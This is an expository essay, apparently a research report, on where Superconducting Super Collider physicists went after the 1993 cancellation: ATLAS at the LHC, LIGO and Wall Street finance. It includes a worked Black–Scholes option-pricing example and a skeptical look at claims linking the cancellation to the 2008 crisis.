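Gil Gilchriese had resigned a tenured post at Cornell to work on the SSC, and headed the Texas laboratory's research division before Fred Gilman did. In *Murdock (Gil) Gilchriese*, an oral history for the American Institute of Physics, he told Zierler (2021) that the job suited neither him nor the laboratory, and that he was briefly out of work before Berkeley hired him in 1990. There he became SDC's project manager under George Trilling, who led the collaboration. He was working on the SSC for Berkeley when Congress cancelled it, so his employer survived the cancellation.

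Trilling then decided to retire, and Gilchriese took over the Berkeley group. His job was to find everyone in it a useful role on ATLAS, and the change took more than a year.

The group knew how to measure particles very close to an intense proton beam. SDC's design placed silicon sensors around the collision point. These are thin wafers that produce an electrical pulse where a charged particle crosses them, so a series of pulses traces the particle's path. Further out, the design had gas-filled tracking chambers, a superconducting magnet to bend the paths, and calorimeters, which absorb particles and measure their energy. Muons pass through all of these, so more chambers outside a thick layer of iron would have detected them.

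The main difficulty was the collision rate, which is the luminosity (a measure of how intense and tightly focused the beams are) multiplied by the cross-section (the effective target area that one proton presents to another). The SSC's planned luminosity of 10³³ per square centimetre per second and a cross-section of about 10⁻²⁵ square centimetres would have produced roughly 100 million collisions a second, many of them releasing dozens of particles. Sensors near the beam had to separate many tracks at once, and they and their electronics had to survive years of radiation.

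CERN planned to run the LHC at ten times the SSC's luminosity, partly to make up for its lower energy. The number of particles released in each collision rises only slowly with energy, so LHC detectors would face the same problems of crowding and radiation damage, but worse. The SSC techniques therefore suited any high-luminosity proton collider. They would have been less valuable at an electron-positron collider, where collisions are much rarer and produce less debris.

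Gilchriese named several techniques from SSC research that physicists later used at the LHC. They included fast silicon sensors, custom integrated circuits, and calorimeters based on liquid argon or on blocks of scintillator, a material that gives off light when a particle crosses it. Another was the pixel detector, which divides the silicon into tiny cells with separate electronics so that two nearby tracks rarely hit the same cell.

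The Berkeley group chose to work on ATLAS's silicon and pixel tracking because of its earlier work for the SSC. Its members brought years of experience and some partly developed solutions, but they still had to design most of what they built. Pixel detectors were at an early stage, so the group had to do much of the basic research on the sensors and electronics itself. Gilchriese worked mostly on how to support and cool the sensors with as little material as possible, because extra material deflects particles before the detector can measure them. The group learned to make carbon-composite supports at Berkeley and shipped the parts to CERN.

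Gilchriese thought that American detector research was ahead of Europe's in the early 1990s because the SSC had brought it more money, and that this caused some friction. He was judging his own side's work nearly 30 years later, and European physicists might remember it differently.

The move was hard for people who had committed themselves to the SSC. They had to choose between ATLAS and CMS, the LHC's two general-purpose detectors. Gilchriese had never worked at CERN, but some of the others knew Peter Jenni, the head of ATLAS, from their time there as postdocs, which gave the group a natural connection.

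He was also used to SDC's management, with its formal DOE reviews and detailed cost estimates. ATLAS, by contrast, depended on money and equipment from many countries, and he thought nobody had a real estimate of its cost. It took him years to see the strength of this arrangement, which was that each country felt responsible for its part and didn't want to let the others down. He also doubted at first that any experiment could run for long at the LHC's luminosity.

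The longest-lasting problem was the wait for data. CERN finished building the LHC in 2008, 15 years after the SSC's cancellation. A postdoc who joined ATLAS in the 1990s could develop instruments but had no collisions to analyse, and young physicists usually need published results to get a permanent post. The Berkeley group therefore had its postdocs build equipment for ATLAS and also analyse data from CDF, an experiment already running at Fermilab's Tevatron. Without a running experiment, the group would probably have struggled to recruit any postdocs.

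### How the United States joined the LHC

The Berkeley group began its move well before the United States agreed to pay for any part of the LHC. Within days of the SSC's cancellation, Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary asked for a panel to draw up a new long-term plan for high-energy physics. Sidney Drell, deputy director of the Stanford Linear Accelerator Center, chaired it. According to Physics Today's *HEPAP Calls for Joining CERN's LHC and for $150 Million Program 'Bump'*, the panel received more than 400 letters and emails and held public meetings around the country. Drell presented its report on 23 May 1994.

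Some of the panel's members had a stake in the outcome. Kevin Einsweiler belonged to the Berkeley group and presented the scientific case for ATLAS, and John Huth was a physics professor at Harvard, which had lost its SSC work. But the panel also included a physicist from another field who had been troubled by the SSC's size and cost, so it didn't represent only the teams that had lost their project.

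The panel advised the United States to join the LHC and suggested contributing about $400 million. Physics Today reported that this would be spread over six years from 1998. AIP's *Vision for the Future of High-Energy Physics* (1994) gives a different schedule, starting with $5 to $10 million in 1995, rising to $60 million a year by 1999, and reaching the total in 2003. AIP's version is more likely to be right because its yearly amounts are consistent with the total. The panel treated the total as a rough guide and wrote in a footnote that there was "nothing magic" about it.

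The panel thought the country should join even if the budget for high-energy physics stayed flat. In that case, the first payments might be only $5 million a year, starting after 1999. The panel also wanted an extra $150 million over three years for work at home, but according to AIP that money never came. If money ran short, the panel advised closing one high-energy physics laboratory rather than cutting funding for all of them.

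DOE and CERN were still negotiating in April 1996, when AIP's *Perspective* (1996) compared their progress with the panel's advice. The following March, Joe Barton, a congressman from the part of Texas where the SSC was being built, attacked the draft agreement. *Revised LHC deal quiets congress* reports that he and many other members of Congress still resented what they saw as Europe's lack of support for the SSC. Negotiators then revised the agreement, and the revised terms guaranteed American scientists a role in research at the LHC.

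The United States and CERN signed their agreement on the LHC on 8 December 1997, according to APS's *US CERN Agreement on the LHC*. The United States promised goods and services worth $531 million and no more, with $450 million from DOE and $81 million from NSF. In CERN's breakdown, $331 million was for ATLAS and CMS and $200 million was for the accelerator. Berkeley, Brookhaven and Fermilab would use $110 million of the accelerator money to design and build equipment for the areas around the detectors, and the other $90 million would go to American companies.

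Because the contribution was mostly equipment, much of the money would support engineers and physicists in the United States. FermiNews (1998) expected Fermilab to do much of the work on the special focusing magnets near the detectors. This was another use for American expertise in superconducting magnets, but it came too late to help magnet specialists in Waxahachie who needed jobs in early 1994.

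The agreement also came too late to pay for Berkeley's move. It was signed more than four years after the SSC's cancellation, and the group seems to have been settled on ATLAS long before that. The laboratory's ordinary DOE funding probably paid most of the salaries in between.

### From GEM to LIGO

Many of the groups in GEM also moved to the LHC. Gary Sanders, GEM's project manager, said that they used GEM's research money to start developing calorimeters and muon detectors, then took the technology to CERN. Some later thanked him for it. He described this to Cohen (1998) in *Gary H. Sanders*, an oral history for the archives of the California Institute of Technology (Caltech).

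Sanders also said that 10% of GEM's people ended up without a job during a transition of about two years, and that the same percentage of all experimental high-energy physicists in the United States had to leave the field. He didn't explain either figure, so they are best treated as a manager's estimates. He and Barry Barish, one of GEM's two scientific leaders, wrote letters and made phone calls for colleagues who needed work, but they couldn't place everyone.

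Neither man needed a new job. Barish was a professor at Caltech and returned to experiments in Italy and at Cornell that he had kept up during the SSC years. Sanders was on loan from the weapons laboratory at Los Alamos. He had doubted that Congress would finish the SSC, so he had kept his job and his house and commuted to Texas every week. After the cancellation, he went back to Los Alamos, where he worked on a gamma-ray telescope and led a team investigating human radiation experiments from the Second World War.

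LIGO, the Laser Interferometer Gravitational-Wave Observatory, was a project of Caltech and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Gravitational waves are tiny distortions of space produced by events such as the collision of two black holes. LIGO looks for them by sending laser light down two long arms at right angles and comparing their lengths. This research had little to do with particle physics, and GEM's muon chambers would have been useless for it.

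By early 1994, LIGO was close to failure. It had done very badly in a technical review in 1992 and a management review in 1993, and NSF had not released any construction money. In February, Caltech asked Barish to replace the director, Rochus Vogt. Barish took a month to decide. He told Cohen (1998), in *Barry C. Barish*, that he had hoped to convince himself LIGO could work, but accepted because he couldn't prove it would fail.

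He asked mainly NSF for a new cost estimate, four years for construction, another two and a half years to get the instruments working, and about $15 million extra, largely to hire stronger staff. He also asked Sanders to come as project manager. After the SSC, Sanders had resolved never to join another experiment whose backers were likely to lose interest before it was finished, but he was persuaded by how strongly Caltech and NSF wanted this one to succeed.

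Barish and Sanders had rescued a project before. In 1991, they formed GEM from the remains of several rejected proposals, after Sanders and two younger physicists cut the cost of a design from $750 million to $500 million. They then learned to prepare the cost estimates, schedules and management plans that government reviewers expected. While LIGO was in trouble, Vogt had asked Barish for GEM's management plan, but disliked its formality.

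At LIGO, they worked out a new cost estimate and schedule and changed parts of the design. Barish organized construction much as he would have for a bridge, so that each person had a superior, a budget and something to deliver by a set date. The plan did well in a review in September 1994, and they took it to NSF's governing board in November. Sanders thought LIGO was easier to build than GEM would have been, although its measurements came closer to the limits set by physics. By October 1998, he estimated that construction was about 90% complete.

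Some of what they brought was technical judgement. Barish thought LIGO's design had not advanced since 1989. He replaced its gas lasers with solid-state ones, which other gravitational-wave projects already used. He also moved as much of the mirror control system as he could from fixed circuits to computers. LIGO had to correct 15 or 20 small movements of its mirrors, and each correction disturbed the others. Barish was new to gravitational waves, but he recognized the problem from the cyclotron he had used as a student, where only an experienced operator knew which knobs to turn together.

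Sanders is the only person who clearly followed Barish from GEM to LIGO. Barish hired many others for LIGO, some of whom may also have worked on the SSC, but it was mainly the leaders who moved. Sanders recalled that about 20 of LIGO's original 30 or 40 staff left after he and Barish arrived. He thought that some resented the newcomers or disliked working to deadlines, and that others were worn out by the conflicts under Vogt, which had started long before.

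LIGO made the first direct detection of gravitational waves in September 2015, from two merging black holes. Barish shared the 2017 Nobel Prize in Physics with Rainer Weiss of MIT and Kip Thorne of Caltech, who had worked towards the detection since the 1970s. Sanders believed Ronald Drever, another of LIGO's founders, had contributed more of its techniques than anyone else. Barish had stepped down as director in 2005, and hundreds of other scientists had worked on LIGO by the time of the detection.

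Barish and Sanders's most plausible claim is that they got LIGO built when it might have been abandoned. Much of the evidence for this is their own testimony, and people can misremember events after only five years. For example, Barish told Cohen that the 1992 election had given Congress a Republican majority, when in fact Democrats controlled both houses until January 1995.

### Harvard's SSC group

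Three physicists, four engineers and a large technical crew at Harvard were devoted to the SSC, according to Hsu in *Supercollider's Cancellation Changes Physicists' Lives*. The SSC was one of four projects in the university's high-energy physics laboratory, so most of the professors had other research to return to. Two engineers lost their jobs, possibly half of those on the project, and the remaining technical staff expected a reorganization.

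Most of the Harvard physicists on the project were designing muon detectors. They worked with Tufts and Brandeis, two nearby universities, and the three groups had met every week for three or four years. Their assembly line at Tufts was two and a half weeks from mass production when the work stopped. Anthony Mann, a Tufts professor who had worked on the SSC full-time, planned to run the line at a modest level to finish testing the design. But he intended to move into other research, such as neutrino astrophysics, partly because he didn't want to keep travelling to Europe.

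The LHC would need muon detectors too. But George Brandenburg, the director of the Harvard laboratory, warned that the Europeans had already divided up much of the work, which left "limited space to join up". He said this about four months after the cancellation, before the Drell panel had reported, so he couldn't have known how much room there would be.

Some American muon groups joined other experiments. The University of Michigan's *Scientists to help build world's largest particle accelerator* describes how seven of its physicists joined ATLAS. Michigan faculty had helped plan experiments for the SSC. At ATLAS, they would work with six other universities on muon chambers made of aluminium tubes about 5.5 metres long, each with a fine high-voltage wire down the middle.

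### What a group needed in order to move

A group could stay together only if another project needed its members' skills. The Berkeley group was unusually well placed because the LHC's higher luminosity made experience with silicon sensors and radiation damage even more valuable than it had been at the SSC. LIGO needed people who could organize construction and satisfy reviewers, so it had a place for GEM's leaders but not for GEM's detector groups as a whole. The new project also had to have work that nobody else had claimed. Berkeley's contacts at CERN and its early start probably helped it find such work.

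Teams also needed someone to keep paying their salaries while they changed experiments. Berkeley's move took more than a year, but Congress had allowed only 90 days of severance pay. Permanent staff at a DOE laboratory could wait that long. Barish and Sanders were also secure because Caltech and Los Alamos were paying them when LIGO made its offers. But GEM had a department of about 100 people in Texas, and those on the SSC laboratory's payroll had no such protection.

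The Harvard case suggests that pay mattered even when people had the same technical experience. Harvard's professors and engineers worked on the same project, but the people laid off were engineers, presumably because their salaries depended on project money. The comparison is imperfect because professors also teach and engineers may have had better prospects in industry. Still, probably no group could have stayed together for a year without pay, however useful its skills were.

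The evidence is weaker on how much a group needed a leader to negotiate for it. Trilling was among the physicists who discussed American participation with CERN, and Gilchriese then found roles for the group's members. The move went ahead even though Trilling retired, so it didn't depend on any one person. Barish was at least as influential, but he could do less for his former colleagues. He had no jobs to offer in the months after the cancellation, and he had nearly finished helping people find work when Caltech called. NSF later gave him money for the staff LIGO needed, who were not necessarily his former GEM colleagues.

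Both cases also come from leaders whose moves worked out, and these leaders may have overestimated their own role in that success. Other groups may have had equally capable leaders but broken up within months because nobody could pay their members, who would have been much harder for a historian to find.

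## Why did banks hire physicists, and did the cancellation send them there?

Banks hired physicists individually, mainly for general skills such as mathematics and programming rather than for their expertise in particle detectors. Most physicists in finance became quants, people who build mathematical models of prices and risks. Much of their work was on derivatives, contracts whose value depends on the price of something else, such as a share or an interest rate.

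### How a quant prices an option

A call option gives its owner the right to buy something at a fixed price, the strike price, on a future date. Suppose a share costs $100 today and an option lets its owner buy one for $100 in a year. If the share then costs $120, the option is worth $20. If the share costs $90, the owner won't use the option and loses only what they paid for it.

The hard part is working out what the option is worth today. A bank that sells one could lose a lot of money if the share price rises, and it can rarely buy the same option more cheaply from someone else. In *My Life as a Quant*, Derman (2004), a former particle physicist who became a quant at Goldman Sachs, explains that the bank instead makes a substitute out of shares and cash. To match a call option, the bank borrows money and buys part of a share. It then adjusts the amount as the share price changes, so that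 its holding gains or loses about as much as the option. Taking a position that cancels a risk in this way is called hedging. The fair price of the option is the cost of making the substitute.

Fischer Black and Myron Scholes published an equation for this cost in 1973. Let V be the value of the option, S the share price, t the time and r the interest rate. The volatility, σ, measures how much the share price typically moves in a year. The equation is

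∂V/∂t + ½σ²S² ∂²V/∂S² + rS ∂V/∂S − rV = 0.

The term ∂V/∂S is the number of shares the bank should hold for each option it has sold. The equation contains no forecast of whether the share will rise, because a rise that costs the bank money on the option earns it money on the shares. The option's value is certain only on the final date, T, when it equals S − K if the share price S is above the strike price K, and zero otherwise, so a quant has to work backwards from that date.

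A change of variables makes this much easier. The version in *An Introduction to Financial Derivatives* (2026) measures time backwards from the final date, replaces the share price with its logarithm, and removes the effect of interest on the option's value:

τ = T − t

x = [ln S + (r − ½σ²)τ] / σ

V = e^(−rτ) u(x, τ)

The chain rule then gives each term of the original equation in terms of u. The time derivative produces a term ru, which cancels the −rV at the end of the equation. Three terms containing ∂u/∂x are left, with coefficients of −(r − ½σ²)/σ, r/σ and −½σ. These add up to zero, so all that remains is

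∂u/∂τ = ½ ∂²u/∂x².

This is the heat equation, which describes how heat spreads along a metal rod, where x is the position on the rod and u is the temperature. The starting temperatures are the option's possible values on the final date, which are zero for prices below the strike price and increase for prices above it. As heat spreads, it smooths the sharp corner at the strike price. The temperature at a point at any later time is an average of the starting temperatures, weighted by a bell curve centered on that point.

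Several substitutions lead to the same result. *A Guided Walk Down Wall Street*, an introduction to finance for physicists, uses a slightly different one from Black and Scholes's own and describes the algebra as "somewhat tedious but straightforward". Working out the average and changing back to the original variables gives the Black–Scholes formula for a call option with a time T left to run:

V = S N(d₁) − K e^(−rT) N(d₂)

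d₁ = [ln(S/K) + (r + ½σ²)T] / (σ√T)

d₂ = d₁ − σ√T

N(d) is the probability that a random number from a standard bell curve is less than d. If the interest rate is 5% and the volatility is 20%, then d₁ is 0.35 and d₂ is 0.15 for the option described above, so N(d₁) is 0.6368 and N(d₂) is 0.5596. The price is 100 × 0.6368 − 95.12 × 0.5596, or about $10.45.

The two parts of this sum are also the amounts the bank spends on shares and borrows to set up the hedge. It buys 0.6368 of a share for $63.68, using $53.23 of borrowed money and the $10.45 it received from the customer. If the share rises to $101, the bank should hold about 0.655 of a share, so it has to buy a little more.

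The hedge isn't exact between adjustments. If the share price suddenly moves by $1 in either direction, the bank loses about one cent. A typical daily move is about $1.26, which costs about 1.5 cents. But the option also becomes about 2.5 cents cheaper each trading day because it has less time left to run, which benefits the bank as the seller. About one cent of that gain pays the interest on the loan, and the other 1.5 cents covers the loss from the share's movement. The Black–Scholes equation expresses this balance.

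### Pricing the same option by simulation

A quant can also price the option by simulating many possible futures. This is a Monte Carlo method, meaning that it uses random numbers to estimate an answer. An exercise sheet from the University of Tübingen sets out the steps. For this option, each simulated share price after one year is

100 × e^(0.03 + 0.2Z),

where Z is a random number from a standard bell curve and 0.03 is the interest rate minus half the square of the volatility. If Z is 1, the share ends at $125.86 and the option pays $25.86. If Z is −1, the share ends at $84.37 and the option pays nothing. The quant repeats this 10,000 times, averages the payments, and multiplies by 0.951 to allow for a year's interest.

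The answer varies between runs because the numbers are random. The standard error, which measures this variation, is the standard deviation of the discounted payments divided by the square root of the number of simulated paths. The standard deviation is about 14.7, so 10,000 paths give a standard error of about 0.15, and roughly two-thirds of runs would produce a price between $10.30 and $10.60. In a programming lesson, Lu priced the same option by simulation and got 10.4579, compared with 10.4506 from the formula. Reducing the standard error to one cent would take more than two million paths.

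An option this simple does not need simulation. Simulation is useful for contracts with no convenient formula, such as one that depends on the average price of several shares over a year.

Particle physicists already knew how to do most of this. The heat equation, changes of variables and averages weighted by a bell curve are standard in a physicist's education. Experimentalists also used Monte Carlo methods to simulate collisions and predict what their detectors would record, and they routinely calculated the statistical error in the results. Joseph Pimbley, a physicist who had moved to Wall Street, wrote in *Physicists in Finance* in January 1997 that most financiers didn't know calculus. He thought a physicist could learn to derive and solve the Black–Scholes equation, and that a new type of contract might need only minor changes to it.

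Banks could look up the published formula without hiring a physicist. They needed physicists mainly to adapt it to contracts it didn't fit.

### What physicists had to learn

Physics courses taught nothing about government bonds, currencies or how traders worked. Pimbley thought a newcomer could be productive within six months and ready for more responsibility within a year. Many entry-level jobs required no knowledge of finance, although physicists could have trouble finding them. When Derman started in the mid-1980s, he had to teach himself because there were hardly any textbooks.

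Derman's first assignment at Goldman Sachs was to fix a model for pricing options on bonds. He began as he would have in physics, by reading the papers and learning the theory, until his boss lost patience and told him the job required only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, and usually not even division. Derman improved the model, but the traders benefited more from the easy-to-use screen he programmed for it, which let them handle many more requests from customers.

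Physicists also had to explain their results in terms that traders and bankers used. Pimbley warned that a mathematical demonstration would have no credibility with them. Some physicists enjoyed the mathematics so much that they neglected these explanations and became isolated.

A more serious difficulty was that prices depend on how people behave. The formula assumes that share prices follow a random walk with no sudden jumps. On 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones index of American shares fell 22.6% in a day. With a volatility of 20% a year, a typical daily move is about 1.3%, so this fall was about 20 times the usual size. Under the model, there would be essentially no chance of such a day in the lifetime of the universe. Volatility had probably risen by then, but no plausible value would make the fall likely.

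A particle physicist can test a theory by recording millions of similar collisions, but a quant can't rerun the week before a crash with different interest rates. *Computing Value* (Derman, 2006) compares financial models to thought experiments, which help people examine cause and effect in a simplified world but aren't fundamental laws. Unlike particles, traders may also change their behaviour because of a model. One of the main questions in *An Engine, Not a Camera* (MacKenzie, 2006), a history of financial models, is how option theory affected the prices it was meant to explain.

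Even without a crash, the quant has to estimate the volatility over the coming year. If it turns out to be 25% rather than 20%, the option should have cost $12.34, or 18% more. This difference is more than ten times the standard error of the simulation. A physicist could easily spend weeks making the calculation more precise even though most of the uncertainty came from the volatility estimate.

### Why banks wanted quants

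The trade in derivatives was very small in 1970, and many of the contracts that later became common would have been illegal in the United States. The Chicago Board Options Exchange, the first modern options market, opened in 1973, the year Black and Scholes published their equation. By June 2004, according to MacKenzie, the world's outstanding derivatives contracts had a total value of $273 trillion. That figure exaggerates their importance, partly because a trader can offset one contract by making another, and both count towards the total. MacKenzie suggests dividing by about 100 to estimate their market value, which gives roughly $2.7 trillion.

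Banks also needed help with bonds. After the 1973 oil crisis, interest rates rose sharply and became harder to predict, and bonds turned out to be much riskier than banks had assumed. Derman told Caravanos (2005), in *Bringing a Scientific Perspective to Wall Street*, that banks responded by hiring mathematicians, computer scientists and physicists, including people from Bell Labs, AT&T's research laboratories.

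Options on bonds are harder to price than options on shares. A share has a single price, but a government pays different interest rates on bonds of different lengths. These rates tend to move together, though not by the same amount. In 1986 Derman joined Fischer Black and Bill Toy at Goldman Sachs to build a model of how these rates might change. *Excerpt of My Life as a Quant in Financial Engineering News* (Derman, 2004) describes how they borrowed a method physicists often use, replacing continuous time with separate steps on a lattice.

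They started from the known one-year interest rate and used the prices of longer bonds to work out what rates the market expected later. Suppose the one-year rate is 5% and a two-year bond pays 5.5% a year. Two successive one-year investments will earn as much as the two-year bond only if next year's one-year rate is about 6%. They then used the market's estimate of volatility to set how widely next year's possible rates spread around that figure. Adding a three-year bond gives the possible rates for the following year, and so on. Once the lattice of rates matches the prices of existing bonds, a quant can use it to price an option on any of them by averaging the possible payments.

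A lattice that covers 30 years in monthly steps has 64,980 points, and the bank has to recalculate it whenever prices change, which would have been hopeless by hand. Anyone could work out a basic Black–Scholes price with printed tables, as MacKenzie notes, but traders needed computers to use such models on a large scale. As computers became cheaper, banks could run these calculations on trading desks, and they needed people who understood both the mathematics and the programs. Physics World's *The great escape to Wall Street* adds that Derman had a practical approach to solving problems, which banks valued even more.

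The contracts were also getting more complicated before the SSC's cancellation. In January 1990, Goldman Sachs created options that paid American investors if the Nikkei index of Japanese shares fell. An investor who held $1,000 of them would receive about $333 if the index fell by a third from its starting level. The exchange rate was set in advance, so changes in the yen didn't affect the dollar payment. But Goldman had offset its own risk with options that paid in yen, so a change in the exchange rate could have wiped out its profit. The bank needed a model for hedging Japanese share prices and the exchange rate together.

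In 1994, many banks lost heavily on bond trading when interest rates rose unexpectedly. Derman writes that banks then expanded their risk management, which created more jobs for quants. Most of the SSC's physicists were looking for work that same year, so even a clear rise in the number of physicists going into finance after 1993 would not be enough to show that the cancellation caused it.

### The first physicists on Wall Street

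Physicists began moving into finance well before the SSC was in trouble. Derman traces the move to the 1970s, when academic jobs became scarce after two decades of growth. American research funding had increased rapidly after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, and many students had entered physics expecting university careers. By the end of the Vietnam War, the economy was weaker and much of the public disliked science that served the military. Theorists who wanted to stay in physics moved from one temporary post to another.

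Most physicists who gave up on the field didn't go straight to a bank. Derman's former colleagues worked on solar energy, oil extraction and telephone systems. Derman himself earned his PhD in 1973 and held research posts until 1980, when the shortage of academic jobs pushed him out of physics. He then spent five years at Bell Labs before growing demand for quants brought him to Goldman Sachs in 1985.

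Goldman Sachs already had perhaps 10 or 20 quants when he joined, though he doesn't say how many were physicists. In the spring of 1986 he attended an options conference with about 100 quants, traders and academics. So many physicists joined investment banks during the 1980s that one recruiter called them "POWs", short for "physicists on Wall Street".

These are one man's recollections, and "so many" might mean only a few dozen. Still, the dates make it hard to believe that the SSC's cancellation created the profession. Physicists were already working as quants before Reagan endorsed building the collider in January 1987.

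The work itself also attracted some physicists. Derman expected to find finance disappointing after 20 years in physics, but options theory had the elegance he was used to, according to CorpWatch's *They Tried to Outsmart Wall Street*. In QuantNet's *Dragon slayer went to the Street*, a physicist who moved to Wall Street in 1993 after a year as a postdoc in New York recalls thinking that the problems left in physics were either too difficult or too tedious. Friends had already gone to business schools for second PhDs, this time in finance. There were also rumours that former physicists earned more than $100,000 in their first year, which would have been tempting even if Congress had kept funding the SSC.

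### The "SSC generation"

Stephen Blyth, a statistician who left academia for Wall Street and later taught at Harvard, makes the best-known case that the cancellation mattered. In *The legacy of the Superconducting Super Collider* (Blyth, 2013), he describes two of his Harvard roommates, who were PhD students in theoretical physics. They saw the academic job market collapsing, and both took jobs at a large investment bank in New York. They told him derivatives seemed mathematically challenging, which prompted him to go to Wall Street too.

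Blyth calls the scientists, engineers and mathematicians who moved from academia to finance in the early 1990s the "SSC generation". He credits them with building the models that let banks and hedge funds trade complex derivatives, and with creating quantitative finance as a subject and a career. Derman's memoir shows that both the modelling and the field had begun in the 1980s, so Blyth is more convincing on how they grew than on how they started. The name is also misleading, because the group includes people like Blyth whose subject had no connection with the collider.

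His story does show how one move could lead to others. When two physicists took jobs at a bank, a statistician followed. Similarly, Pimbley saw that many financial firms had no physicists, while those with the most tended to have physicists as hiring managers. A few people who left physics in 1993 or 1994 could therefore have led many more into finance. But some firms already had groups of physicists by then, so new graduates could have followed those earlier arrivals without the SSC's physicists.

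*The Legacy of the Super Collider* (Blyth 2013), an earlier version of the article, also compares Harvard graduates before and after the financial crisis. In June 2008, 28% of graduating seniors who were starting full-time jobs were going into finance, but fewer than 10% of graduates chose finance in 2012. These figures come from different surveys and may not cover the same group. Both describe new bachelor's graduates in all subjects, most of whom were young children when Congress cancelled the SSC. They show that finance had become a fashionable career, but they have little bearing on why physicists had gone into it 15 years earlier.

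### Did the cancellation help cause the 2008 crisis?

Other writers have linked the SSC's cancellation more directly to the financial crisis. In 2011, when the United States was about to close the Tevatron, NPR quoted a letter to the New York Times from two researchers. They wrote that many of the physicists who lost their jobs in 1993 had gone to Wall Street, and asked whether it wouldn't be better to have physicists smashing protons than designing collateralized debt obligations. Collateralized debt obligations give investors a claim on the payments from a collection of loans, and many of the obligations that failed in the crisis depended on American mortgages.

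In *Could this be how the boffins took over?*, the newspaper columnist English (2012) repeated a book's version of the story, in which Congress saved $10 billion by scrapping the collider and then had to spend $3.7 trillion rescuing the banks. English added that this version was fiction. Blyth similarly says that the $700 billion Congress authorized in October 2008 to buy troubled assets would have paid for roughly 65 colliders. But that was a limit on what the Treasury could spend on assets that might recover some of their value, so it doesn't measure the final cost of the rescue.

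The cancellation could have caused the crisis only if many of the SSC's physicists went to banks and built models that nobody else would have built, and if those models were an important cause of the crisis. There is no good evidence for the first condition, and the second is implausible. Banks were also hiring mathematicians, computer scientists, engineers and economists, and Black and Scholes had published their equation two decades before the cancellation. If all the SSC's physicists had stayed in research, banks would probably have hired other people who used much the same methods.

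Blyth has a better argument for the third step. He thinks many quants relied too heavily on mathematical models and that the events of 2008 showed that some of their basic assumptions were wrong. This is a reasonable criticism of how the banks used models, but it doesn't depend on where the quants came from. Derivatives markets were also dangerous well before the SSC was cancelled. On the morning after the 1987 crash, the Chicago Mercantile Exchange was still $400 million short of the payments it needed, and a bank agreed to cover the gap three minutes before trading was due to start. MacKenzie suggests that a failure there could have spread panic through the American financial system.

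Blyth is more cautious than many people who repeat the story. He writes that it is "hard to prove a direct causal link" between the cancellation, the rise of financial engineering and the crisis.

### How many of the SSC's physicists could have become quants?

By one estimate, about half of the laboratory's 190 PhD physicists, or roughly 95 people, left physics. Some of them went into work outside banking, but even all 95 would have equalled less than 7% of the 1,450 people who earned physics PhDs in the United States in 1994. Banks could therefore recruit from a much larger supply of new physicists each year.

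This comparison doesn't show what share of the physicists already in finance came from the SSC, because there were far fewer of them. Pimbley guessed from his own experience that there were between 100 and 1,000 worldwide, counting only people with PhDs in the most mathematical jobs. 95 people would have been less than a tenth of the total if the true number was near 1,000, but almost all of it if the number was near 100. The low figure is possible, but it is hard to reconcile with Derman's account of physicists flocking to banks in the 1980s.

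Pimbley wrote that physicists typically went into finance straight from graduate school or a postdoc, and that fewer had held full-time jobs as physicists. He was writing only three years after the SSC closed, so a large group from Waxahachie should still have been noticeable. He would have been well placed to see one in New York, although he could have missed people at firms elsewhere.

The figure of 95 leaves out the detector collaborations, which had about 2,000 scientists and engineers. Some of their junior members lost their funding, and Jim Dunlea of GEM was soon working at Fidelity Investments through a consulting firm. Nobody seems to have counted how many collaboration members went into finance, so the number of physicists who moved there from SSC projects could be larger than the laboratory's staff list suggests. As an illustration, 5% of the 2,000 would add 100 people, but most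 senior members had university posts to return to.

This evidence suggests that the SSC's own physicists added few people to a profession that was already growing. That would change only if a surprisingly large number had moved into it from the detector collaborations.

### Students who never worked in Texas

The cancellation could have had a larger effect on physicists who had never worked on the SSC. A student finishing a PhD in 1993 might have expected the collider to provide research posts and data for the next 20 years. When Congress stopped it, a career in particle physics became less attractive even to someone whose current job was safe. Blyth's roommates were students at Harvard, so they fit this explanation better than one about SSC staff losing their jobs.

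If the cancellation had persuaded just 2% of the new physics PhDs in 1994 to go into finance, that would have been 29 people. Over four years, the same rate would have added up to about 116, more than the 95 people from the laboratory who left physics.

Students already had good reasons to leave before the cancellation. Academic hiring had been getting worse since about 1990, and banks had been recruiting physicists for years. Blyth says his roommates reacted to the collapse of the academic job market, but he doesn't say whether they would have stayed if the SSC had survived. A review of *Physicists on Wall Street and Other Essays on Science and Society* attributes physicists' move to finance in the 1980s and 1990s to the poor job market in physics, the spread of mathematical methods in finance, and the difference in pay. The cancellation could have made the job market worse without being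 the main cause of the move.

To isolate the effect of the cancellation, a researcher would need to know how many physicists entered finance each year from about 1988 to 2000, and which branch of physics they came from. The researcher could then compare particle physicists with physicists whose work didn't depend on the SSC. Both groups faced weak university hiring and growing demand from banks, but the cancellation hurt particle physicists much more.

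For example, suppose the share of new particle physicists going into finance rose from 3% before the cancellation to 8% afterwards, while the share of other new physicists doing so rose from 2% to 5%. The first share rose by five percentage points and the second by three, so the estimated effect of the cancellation would be two points. This assumes that both shares would have changed by the same amount without the cancellation. If banks particularly wanted particle physicists for their experience with simulation, growing demand could produce the same pattern even if the collider had not been cancelled.

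The numbers might also be too small to give a clear answer. If 200 people a year earned PhDs in particle physics, 8% would be only 16 people, and random differences between classes could easily hide an effect of two percentage points. A researcher would have to combine data from several years before and after 1993. Records of first jobs would also miss anyone who, like Derman, spent years in another industry before moving to a bank. Comparing American particle physicists with British ones would help, because the British could also find finance jobs in London, but their main laboratory, CERN, was still planning a new collider.

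No such count seems to exist for the early 1990s. Pimbley wrote that no survey or professional body tracked physicists in finance, and that probably few firms had counted their own. The American Institute of Physics later collected more detail. Its *Physics Doctorates* (2016) lists business or finance as a separate field of employment for the classes of 2013 and 2014, but those classes graduated two decades too late to be used to test the effect of the SSC's cancellation.

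The best available figures for the right period cover industry as a whole. National Science Foundation data that Mulvey presented show that in 2001, 54% of people who had earned physics PhDs between 1991 and 1995 were working in industry, compared with 41% of those who had earned them in the five years before that period and 46% of those who had earned them in the five years after. One would expect this pattern if the bad job market had pushed an unusually large share of graduates out of universities and government. But industry includes engineering, software and industrial research as well as banks, and many of these people finished their PhDs before the cancellation. The figures can't separate the effect of the cancellation from that of the earlier job shortage.

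Mulvey also listed the ten companies that employed the most PhD physicists in a 2004 survey, and none of them was a bank. The ten, which included technology firms such as IBM and Raytheon, employed 20% of the private-sector physicists who responded. The survey covered only members of physics societies, and a physicist who had spent ten years at a bank had less reason to remain a member. Quants are therefore probably underrepresented, by an unknown amount.

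## What did physicists do in computing?

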